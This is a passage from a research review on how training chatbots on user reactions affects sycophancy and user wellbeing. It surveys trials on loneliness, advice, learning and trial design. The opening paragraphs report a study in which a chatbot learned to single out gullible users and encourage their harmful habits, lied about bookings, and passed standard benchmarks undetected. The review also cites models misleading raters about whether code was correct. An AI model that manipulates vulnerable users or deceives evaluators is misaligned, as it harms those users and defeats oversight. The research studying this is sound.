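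In the most important experiment, only some of the simulated therapy users were designed to react positively to harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when the susceptible users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

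If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the 98% of users who disliked harmful encouragement would outweigh the 2% who liked it. Once it can tell the two groups apart, it earns the most reward by giving each group the replies that group prefers. Training on paid raters' judgments gives it less opportunity to tailor replies this way, because it usually has no information about who will judge them, whereas it can learn a lot about a user from their messages and any memory of earlier chats.

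Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the problem, as the model's scores were the same before and after training with 2% susceptible users. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking people out of the trip.

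The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers designed the settings to reward manipulation, and they describe the risky-choices setting as unrealistic. They also used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and no real users. Still, the therapy result requires only that a few people reward harmful replies and that the model can identify them from their messages, and both conditions are plausible.

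Training a chatbot to plan further ahead wouldn't solve this, since the reward would still be the user's approval. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

### The "alignment myopia" argument

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make a general case against relying on immediate reactions. *Alignment* here means getting AI systems to act in line with people's intentions and values. The researchers, who work at Google, use *alignment myopia* for a focus on immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

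1. Developers steer chatbots largely by short-term signals, such as ratings and comparisons.
2. These signals register benefits that people notice at once, such as comfort or a finished task, and miss costs that build up slowly, such as lost skills or weaker friendships.
3. Many people use chatbots again and again, so slow costs have time to grow.
4. Training on these signals therefore favours behaviour that makes the slow costs worse.
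5. Alignment methods should therefore take long-term effects into account.

The claim that short-term signals miss harms that develop slowly is convincing when users want help with a quarrel or a low mood, but much less so when they only need a spreadsheet formula that works.

It is harder to show that training on these signals worsens harms that develop slowly. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. But specialists might lose the same skills with a system trained only to be accurate, because they would still practise less. Denton and colleagues also say that training methods are not the only cause of the harms they list. The argument is stronger for sycophancy, because users' preference for agreement can enter the reward directly.

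User reactions are only one of several training signals, so the first premise is also incomplete. OpenAI says its signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. Before using any reward, developers also train models on example answers from people or other models. Sharma and colleagues write that training now often includes artificial examples generated from written principles, though human feedback "continues to play a central role".

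Denton and colleagues reply that methods based on written principles still mostly judge one output at a time. They are right about when the judgment takes place, but a principle can reflect knowledge about later effects. A doctor who refuses antibiotics for a cold decides on the spot, using evidence that others gathered over years. A principle such as "in a quarrel, ask how the other person saw it" could work the same way if trials showed that it helped. Without such evidence, the principle rests on its writers' guess about what helps.

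Expert raters can apply long-term knowledge too, but models can fool them. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead raters about whether factual answers and computer code were correct. Developers can check some tasks without human raters, for example by running code against a set of tests. They have no such test for advice about a friend, the kind of conversation where flattery does the most harm.

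Some evidence suggests that a mixture of signals helps. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies and tested it on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Another model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Choosing the best of a larger number of replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. So this reward model did not favour disempowering replies as strongly as the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't steer away from them either. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a real difference.

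Even if developers should consider long-term effects, they still have to decide which effects to measure. Denton and colleagues warn that video and social media platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", but mostly measured it as retention. A chatbot company could do the same and end up rewarding dependence. Denton and colleagues also accept that people disagree about what is good for them, so a developer who overrides a user's immediate preference needs to say whose idea of wellbeing it is using.

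### Current practice and sycophancy scores

Companies disclose the types of reward they use in training more readily than the weight each one gets. Han and colleagues published the weights for Meta's experiment, but these may differ from the ones in its products. OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o describe the types of reward without giving their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a thumbs-up counted. After the rollback, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

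In the widest comparison of chatbots with people, the published version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, the models were on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. If people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. Fortune (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek among those tested, so the tendency isn't limited to one company's training. The study first appeared in 2025, and its scores may not hold for models released since.

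Instructions can change the behaviour without new training. Lee describes a study by De la Rosa and Madisetti (2026) of 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own answers brought the reduction to 77%. The study involved no real people, so it doesn't show whether the instruction prevents harm. Lee points out that the instruction may also be commercially unattractive. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them, so a company that made such an instruction the default might see its ratings fall.

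## What trials of AI assistants find after days and weeks

People who ask whether chatbots harm their users may be asking whether using an assistant does harm, whether a particular style of reply does harm, or whether training on user reactions produces that style. Each question needs a different experiment. To study use, researchers randomly assign people to get an assistant or to give one up. To study reply style, they give everyone a chatbot and vary only how it replies. To study training, they would have to train two copies of a model, one with user reactions in the reward and one without, and compare how the copies behave. Nearly all the trials with real users test use or reply style.

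### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. When asked about their most frequent use of ChatGPT, 84% of participants named productivity. Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

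Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = .028). This is a small change, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more supported. The difference in time spent socialising grew over time, and working time did not measurably change.

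In about 8% of the written answers, participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked the chatbot for, such as recipes. In 42%, they reported little or no change in their social life. If this explains the result, it is a case of displacement, which ratings can't detect.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations (p = .016). The 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The benefit may therefore have lasted because people had got used to asking each other for help, or because they were still using AI less.

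The main weakness is uneven dropout. The last survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group. Payment may explain this, since participants earned a bonus of \$80 for the longer break and less than \$6 for the shorter one. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had recorded. Participants also knew which group they were in, and may have expected a break from AI to make them more sociable. If they had simply given hopeful answers, though, their reported mood and general wellbeing should also have improved, and neither improved significantly.

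Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but how many minutes a day people had spent using ChatGPT made no detectable difference.

### Time spent with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of ChatGPT and loneliness. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes spent by those using text.

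By the end of the four weeks, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But the researchers didn't randomise how much time people spent with it. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't account for that. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

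Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the voice affected how long people talked. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is probably keener on it than someone who talks to an engaging voice for six minutes. If keener users are also lonelier, text will look worse than voice even if neither has any effect. The fairest comparison would be between everyone assigned to voice and everyone assigned to text, regardless of how long they used it.

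After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent on it.

Studies that follow people who already use companion chatbots cover longer periods, but they are observational, so researchers record who uses a chatbot rather than assigning people to use one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. The association was very small. Through continued use, one standard deviation more use at the start was associated with 0.03 standard deviations lower wellbeing a year later.

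Spending less time with people in person accounted for most of the association, which fits the results of the ChatGPT break. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. People may turn to a companion chatbot after losing touch with friends. The 63% of participants who didn't answer the second survey may also have had different experiences.

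### Giving people a chatbot

Randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot avoids the problem that those who choose one may already differ from those who don't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but this measure did not separate helpful effects from harmful ones.

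The trial had about 90 people in each group. At that size, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the ChatGPT experiment. The result is evidence against large average effects, good or bad, from three weeks with a companion.

Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot called Sunnie, did better. In the study reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list. Users got a short mood check-in, a conversation, and then a suggested activity, often one involving other people, such as complimenting someone. The researchers asked them to use the app twice a week, and on average they used it three or four days a week.

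Positive feelings were 0.23 standard deviations higher in the app group than in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and 0.33 higher after six. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students with the app. Their resilience and sense of belonging also increased, while their mindfulness and general flourishing held steady and those of the waiting-list group declined. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, perhaps because students did not have to be unwell to join the trial.

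These results need some caution. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. A waiting list doesn't control for the effect of being offered something helpful. None of the tests for a growing difference between the groups would pass a strict correction for the 11 outcomes in the paper's main table, since the smallest p-value is .013. The last survey came while students still had the app, so the trial doesn't show whether the gains lasted without it. The Mexican trial of Mindsurf gives stronger evidence on this point, because the benefits lasted six months while use fell.

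Still, the results from Flourish and the ChatGPT break are compatible, because "using AI" covers different activities. People may ask an assistant a question instead of asking a friend, while an app that suggests talking to a friend may lead them to do so.

### Advice that people follow

Luettgau and colleagues tested a narrower kind of use, a single conversation about a personal problem. They randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. Participants discussed their health, career or relationships in eight versions and their hobbies in the ninth. The first eight differed in whether the researchers told the model to be especially careful, whether they asked it for concrete steps, and whether it had the participant's background information.

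Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) on the researchers' combined wellbeing scale than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o also gave plenty of advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed it. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

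A system trained on how people in these data felt at the end of a chat would learn to steer users from their problems to their hobbies. The later measurement gives no reason to prefer either kind of chat.

Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This was equally true in the hobby group, which suggests that people who act on suggestions tend to be doing better anyway, or tend to report that they are. Giving GPT-4o background information about the participant raised wellbeing at follow-up slightly, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08).

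Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the null result doesn't show that AI advice is useless compared with no conversation. The result also relies on participants' own reports of what they did after one session. An automatic filter removed potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached about 1% of participants. Users of ordinary chatbots might not have that protection.

### Replies that take the user's side

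The trials of reply style differ in that every group being compared gets a reply. Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two, participants read about a conflict, imagined being the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and saw a single reply. In the third, a live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own.

After the live chat, people whose chatbot had endorsed their actions felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 0.61 points more willing to return. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined conflicts, where people had less at stake and knew less about the situation. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had seen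 critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen endorsements.

A friendly tone didn't cause this. In one experiment, the researchers varied warmth separately from agreement and found that a warm, humanlike style had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or whether they would make amends. Neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. This result helps interpret Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, in which warmth and sycophancy rose together.

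The researchers measured only willingness to use the chatbot again, straight after one session, although the study's title mentions "dependence". They also compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved, without a neutral version, so some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from criticism increasing it rather than agreement reducing it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with both limitations in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, many involving a doubtful plan such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

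People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people who used the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, but declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A developer measuring this feeling would therefore have seen a good result on the first day and a better one by the last.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot later reported less satisfaction with real-life social contact than users of the neutral one (an average of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, adjusted p = .022). They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, though they didn't spend less time with others. The groups showed no detectable difference in emotional wellbeing, intellectual humility or how well they felt understood by other humans.

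The evidence of harm is therefore a drop of about a fifth of a point on one scale, which the researchers had preregistered as an exploratory outcome. The drop is relative to the neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied with no chatbot. In another one-session experiment, with 1,099 people, sycophantic replies did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than neutral replies did. This makes it more likely that criticism accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, though blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes.

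### Finished work and lasting skill

Learning is easier to test than wellbeing, because researchers can take the assistant away and set an exam. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students either one of two maths assistants built on GPT-4 or no assistant. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had instructions to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of solutions.

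| | Grades on practice problems, with AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher than with no AI | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher than with no AI | No detectable loss |

A developer who used practice grades to choose between the two assistants would have picked the tutor, which was also the better choice for learning. But the same grades made the ordinary chatbot look much better than no assistant, when it actually left students worse off. An immediate measure can therefore be useful for choosing which version to offer even when it is unreliable for deciding whether to offer one at all.

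*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says the tutor result suggests, but doesn't establish, that design can prevent the harm. The researchers who tested the tutor randomized the software but didn't fully observe how students were thinking while they used it. They also detected no loss, which is weaker evidence than showing there was none.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) gives some support to the ordinary chatbot's result. In randomized trials with 1,222 people, AI help with tasks such as maths and reading improved performance at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more often.

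Yet an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations), and they wrote better essays without help.

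One reason may be the time limit, since students couldn't use AI to finish early and leave. Those who had AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up, and their most common request was for an explanation. At home, a student might well use the same chatbot just to finish the essay sooner.

How students used AI also seemed to matter. Among those who used it, 61% worked with it much as they would with a tutor, while 9% had it do the work for them. The second group submitted highly rated essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI. This fits the maths trial, but students chose how to use the chatbot, and the second group was only about seven people.

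### The results side by side

| Study | Design | Early result | Later result | Main weakness | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users; 14 days or 1 day without AI | Less loneliness (−0.10 SD), more contact in person | Still less lonely two weeks after the trial (−0.16 SD) | Uneven dropout; participants knew their group | Use |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people; four weeks of ChatGPT by text or voice | Voice increased daily use | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent | Time spent not randomized; no group without a chatbot | Use, weakly; voice and topic |
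| Zhang and colleagues (observational) | 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users, after a year | Not measured | Sustained use went with slightly lower wellbeing | No random assignment; heavy dropout | Use, weakly |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people; Replika or word games for three weeks | No short-term effect reported | No significant overall effect on social health | Too small to detect modest effects | Use |
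| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 486 students; Flourish or a waiting list for six weeks | More positive feelings by week 4 | Larger gain by week 6; no change in depression or anxiety | Waiting-list comparison; authors with ties to the company | Use of a purpose-built app |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults; one chat about a problem or a hobby | Slightly lower wellbeing after discussing a problem | 75.6% reported following advice; no wellbeing difference | One session; everyone used a chatbot | Use for advice |
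| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people; one endorsing or critical reply or chat | Higher ratings and trust, less willingness to make amends | Not measured | Intentions only; no neutral replies | Reply style |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults; three chatbot styles or none for three weeks | Felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot | Less satisfied with social contact; no wellbeing difference | Small effect on an exploratory outcome | Reply style |
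| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students; ordinary chatbot, tutor or no AI | Practice grades up 48% and 127% | Unaided grades down 17% with the ordinary chatbot; no detectable loss with the tutor | No detected loss is not proof of no loss | Use and reply style |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates; AI allowed or forbidden | Test scores up 0.28 SD | Up 0.21 SD a week later | Students chose how to use AI | Use |

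General wellbeing hardly changed in several of these trials or in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. This is some evidence against large average effects over a few weeks, but the trials compared different things: two weeks without AI versus one day, problems versus hobbies, agreement versus neutrality, and warmth versus coldness. Only the first comparison is about how much people use AI. Most of the effects that did appear were on more specific outcomes, such as loneliness, satisfaction with other people or an exam grade, which a trial measuring only overall wellbeing would not have detected.

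Many of the experiments also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. This matters most for results about a particular product, such as how often people follow its advice. It matters less for the effect of an assistant agreeing with its users, since the researchers set that style themselves and could set it in a newer model too.

### Where the agreeable style comes from

None of these trials trained a chatbot on its users' reactions, but they support one part of the argument that such training leads to sycophancy, namely that people reward sycophantic replies. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more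 likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A reward model fitted to such choices would give sycophantic replies higher scores.

Cheng and colleagues write that optimizing for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. They infer this from people's preferences and didn't test it in their experiments. They did find that commercial models endorse users' actions far more often than people do, and Ibrahim and colleagues needed a second processing step to remove validating language from GPT-4o's replies before they could call them neutral. These observations show that ordinary models leaned towards agreement, but not whether the lean came from user ratings, paid raters, example answers or the text the models first learned from.

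Evidence about training itself has to come from cases such as the GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts. That evidence is mixed, since only the GPT-4o update produced clear sycophancy. User reactions can reflect many things besides a preference for agreement, and a model may learn one of those first.

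## Running micro-randomized trials on AI assistants

Most of the trials in the previous section assigned each person one chatbot, or one style of reply, throughout. A developer who wants to know when a particular kind of reply helps needs to randomize the kind of reply repeatedly within each person's conversations. Researchers have only begun to run such trials on language models.

### Feedback for trainee therapists

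*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a graduate psychotherapy course. For five weeks, 25 students practised by talking aloud to patients played by a language model. After each session, the software picked one of four review activities with equal probability. Two of the four included feedback from a second language model, which commented on what the student had said and suggested alternatives. In two, the student reflected on the whole session, and in the other two, on particular replies. The student then rated how useful the practice had been from 1 to 7.

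| Estimated rating (difference from the first cell, 95% interval) | Reflect on the whole session | Reflect on particular replies |
|---|---|---|
| No AI feedback | 4.61 | 4.06 (−0.55; −2.18 to 1.08) |
| AI feedback | 4.66 (+0.05; −0.91 to 1.02) | 5.90 (+1.29; 0.29 to 2.29) |

Neither component helped by itself. If their effects had added up, the combination would have lowered the rating by 0.50 points, but it did 1.79 points better than that. The intervals are wide, so the true interaction could be much smaller. A likely reason for the interaction is that the combined exercise showed students their own reply next to the AI's and asked them to write a new one. Students changed their reply in 15 of 17 such exercises, and in 10 of those they merged the AI's suggestion with their own wording.

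Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions. A software fault also hid the questions in 48% of the cases where students should have reflected on the whole session, which includes the activity that served as the baseline. Louie and colleagues left those cases out. Including them reduced the gain from the combination to 1.00 (0.32 to 1.67).

The best-rated activity also led to fewer strong questions in the student's next practice session (−0.129, interval −0.25 to −0.01), according to software that scored the transcripts. This is weak evidence of a conflict between an immediate reaction and a later result. The team compared three activities with the baseline on four skills, and two of the 12 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about 0.6. Asking fewer questions also may not be worse, since the course had moved on from basic listening to harder topics such as ending therapy.

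The closest thing to a distal outcome was a questionnaire about the students' confidence in their counselling skills. The team emailed the last round during exam week and received at most ten responses.

### Messages that people rated as helpful

Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Physical Activity and Tailored Behavior Change Messaging*, designed a seven-day trial of messages that encourage walking. Each day, the software picked one of four methods at random: sending a random template, having a bandit algorithm choose the template, having a language model choose and rewrite one, or having the bandit choose and the model rewrite. The team planned to record step counts, motivation and how much people liked each message. Five people took part in this pilot, too few to compare the methods.

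*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-week study that followed, which had 54 active participants and added a fifth method, a language model that could also see the person's earlier messages and ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the helpfulness of random templates 2.62 on average and bandit-chosen templates 2.76. The three methods that used a language model averaged between 3.79 and 3.89, with no significant differences among them. The bandits therefore added no detectable benefit, though each had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from.

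There is no evidence that the messages people rated highest got them to walk more or made them more motivated. Neither paper reports step counts. Participants filled in a motivation questionnaire before and after, but only 28 completed the second one. The software also chose each day's message from among all five methods, so any change over the month would be weak evidence about which method caused it.

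The ratings may also have had little to do with motivation. Before each message, participants wrote a few lines about their day, which the templates did not use. Someone who mentioned the death of a close relative and got a generic reply felt ignored. Hofer and colleagues conclude that comparing a language model with fixed templates mixes up how the software writes a message with whether the message responds to what the person wrote.

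### A coaching trial that will count steps

A larger trial now under way has behaviour as its main outcome. *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study* (Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues) describes an app-based study that began recruiting in March 2026 and aims to enrol 15,000 adults in the United States and Britain. It includes a two-week crossover trial. In one week, participants get daily coaching prompts that a language model writes to suit their readiness to change, and in the other they get a generic reminder to walk 7,000 steps. The software randomizes only the order of the two weeks, so this is not a micro-randomized trial. An earlier comparison strongly favoured the model's prompts over human coaches' prompts, and the trial will test whether the model's prompts also make people walk more.

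The team wants to recruit 1,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 500 steps a day. It assumes that step counts have a standard deviation of 3,000, that a person's step counts in the two weeks have a correlation of 0.7, and that 20% of participants will drop out. Under those assumptions, about 230 people with complete data would be enough, so the full trial should be able to detect a difference of roughly 270 steps a day.

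Schmiedmayer and colleagues acknowledge that a week is too short to show lasting change. The crossover design could also lead the trial to underestimate a lasting benefit. If a week of coaching starts a walking habit, people who get the coaching first will keep walking more during their week of generic reminders, so the difference between the weeks will shrink and the coaching will look less effective. The planned analysis includes a term for such carryover, but with only two periods, carryover is hard to separate from other differences between the groups.

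### A worked design for a general chatbot

The following design is illustrative, and its numbers are assumed. A company wants to know how its chatbot should begin when a user brings up a quarrel. In *validating first*, the chatbot opens by acknowledging how the user feels. In *questioning first*, it opens with one open question, such as how the other person saw things. The chatbot doesn't tell the user they were right in either opening reply, and it carries on as usual afterward.

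**Decision points and probabilities.** The trial runs for four weeks with users who have agreed to take part. A session is a decision point if the user's first message describes a problem with another person. The software then picks one of the two openings at random, each with probability 0.5, at most once a day.

**Exclusions.** The software does not randomly assign a style if the message mentions self-harm or abuse, shows signs of delusion or acute distress, or comes from someone under 18. Those users get the chatbot's normal safety responses, and the analysis counts them as unavailable. The software also skips random assignment if the user asks for something specific, such as just being listened to. If signs of distress appear later in the conversation, the chatbot drops the assigned style at once. The analysis still counts the session under that style, because removing it could make the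 two groups differ.

**Outcomes.** At the end of the session, the user rates its helpfulness from 1 to 7. Two weeks later, they answer a short survey about how much progress they have made with the problem and how much they regret what they did about it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, also measured regret about what people had shared and about their decisions. Low regret can mean that things went well or that the user never found out how the friend felt, so the user also reports whether the two have spoken since. The company names progress as the main follow-up outcome before the trial starts.

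Because the randomization probabilities are equal and constant, the basic estimate for each outcome is a difference between two averages. For the follow-up, that difference is a distal causal excursion effect for eligible sessions. If the opening makes someone come back for more advice, the estimate therefore includes the results of that advice.

**Sample size.** With two equally likely openings, 80% power requires about $31.4/d^2$ answers, by the earlier formula. Suppose each person has four eligible sessions, rates half of them (close to the therapy students' rate) and answers 60% of the follow-ups. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 84% of participants answered a survey four weeks after the trial ended, but a commercial chatbot would probably get a lower response rate.

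| Outcome and assumed effect | Answers needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 0.2 SD | 785 | 390 |
| Follow-up, 0.1 SD | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| Follow-up, 0.05 SD | 12,600 | 5,200 |
| Follow-up, 0.02 SD | 78,500 | 33,000 |

The smaller follow-up effects are more realistic. The company would see an effect of 0.05 if the opening changed the outcome by one standard deviation in one session out of 20 and did nothing in the rest. In *Tailored to you*, personalisation over several sessions changed regret by an estimated 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. A single session can have later effects. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 56% of people who had talked once to a chatbot designed to change how they saw the breakup reported a sudden insight when asked a week later, compared with 23% of those who had no conversation. But having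 a conversation at all should make a bigger difference than changing the first reply.

The number of eligible sessions is also a guess, which the company could check before the trial. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a protocol for people with chronic pain who use the Wysa app, describes a planned four-week trial to count how often the conditions for each message arise. The researchers will use the counts to set the probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomized trial.

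A company mainly interested in the later outcome may need fewer participants if it randomizes each person only once. Suppose each opening shifts some general outcome, such as satisfaction with friendships, by 0.05 standard deviations, and four sessions add up to 0.2. If the company gave each person the same opening all month, it would need 785 people to answer one final survey, which would take about 1,300 participants instead of 5,200. But it would learn less about when each opening works. It could also run both designs at once, giving some users a fixed opening and others a new random one each session.

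### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a notification

The designers of a notification app have read the texts it sends, but a chatbot's designers choose an instruction, and the model then writes a different reply each time. In *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) treat this as a two-stage problem. The software picks a prompt, then the model randomly generates a text, and only the text affects the user. A trial therefore estimates the effect of giving an instruction to one version of one model, and updating the model halfway through would change the treatment.

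The chatbot may also follow the instruction only some of the time. If it validates first in 90% of the sessions where it should and in 30% of those where it shouldn't, the groups differ in only 60% of sessions. An effect of 0.05 then shrinks to 0.03, and the trial needs almost three times as many people. Brooks and colleagues point out that designers can generate replies without sending them to anyone, so the company can measure how often the chatbot follows the instructions and improve them before the trial. It should also compare the length of the replies, because a preference for longer replies could be mistaken for a preference for validation.

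Ignoring the draws and comparing the sessions in which the chatbot validated most with those in which it validated least can mislead, because the chatbot's words depend partly on the user's. Someone who sounds hurt will get more sympathy under either instruction. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, show that simple estimates of a text feature's effect can be badly biased for this kind of reason, and propose a statistical correction.

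Users also steer the conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical therapist and internet troll who each get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. They had the same assignment but very different conversations because of who they were. Likewise, randomizing the opening of a chat about a quarrel reveals the effect of that opening and whatever it leads to, but not the effect of a whole validating conversation.

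Fresh and Shin suggest moving the randomization to the turn the researchers care about. When a user announces a decision, such as ending the friendship, the software could randomize whether the next reply asks about it. The result would apply only to conversations that reach that point. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes an exercise-coaching chatbot that already makes choices mid-conversation. If a user rates their stress above 2 out of 5, a bandit picks a short exercise, such as relaxation, and learns from the user's rating of how well it worked. Randomizing that choice with fixed probabilities and adding a later survey would show whether the exercises with the best ratings also help for longer.

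The chatbot's memory connects sessions that the trial randomizes separately. A chatbot that started from the user's feelings on Monday may bring up that conversation on Thursday, when it has been assigned to question first. The estimates remain valid for a chatbot that switches between openings at random, but a real product would probably use only one. A user may also discuss the same quarrel in three sessions, and each two-week survey then reflects all three. The company could randomize once per quarrel instead of once per session, which is closer to how a finished product would behave but leaves fewer random assignments to analyse.

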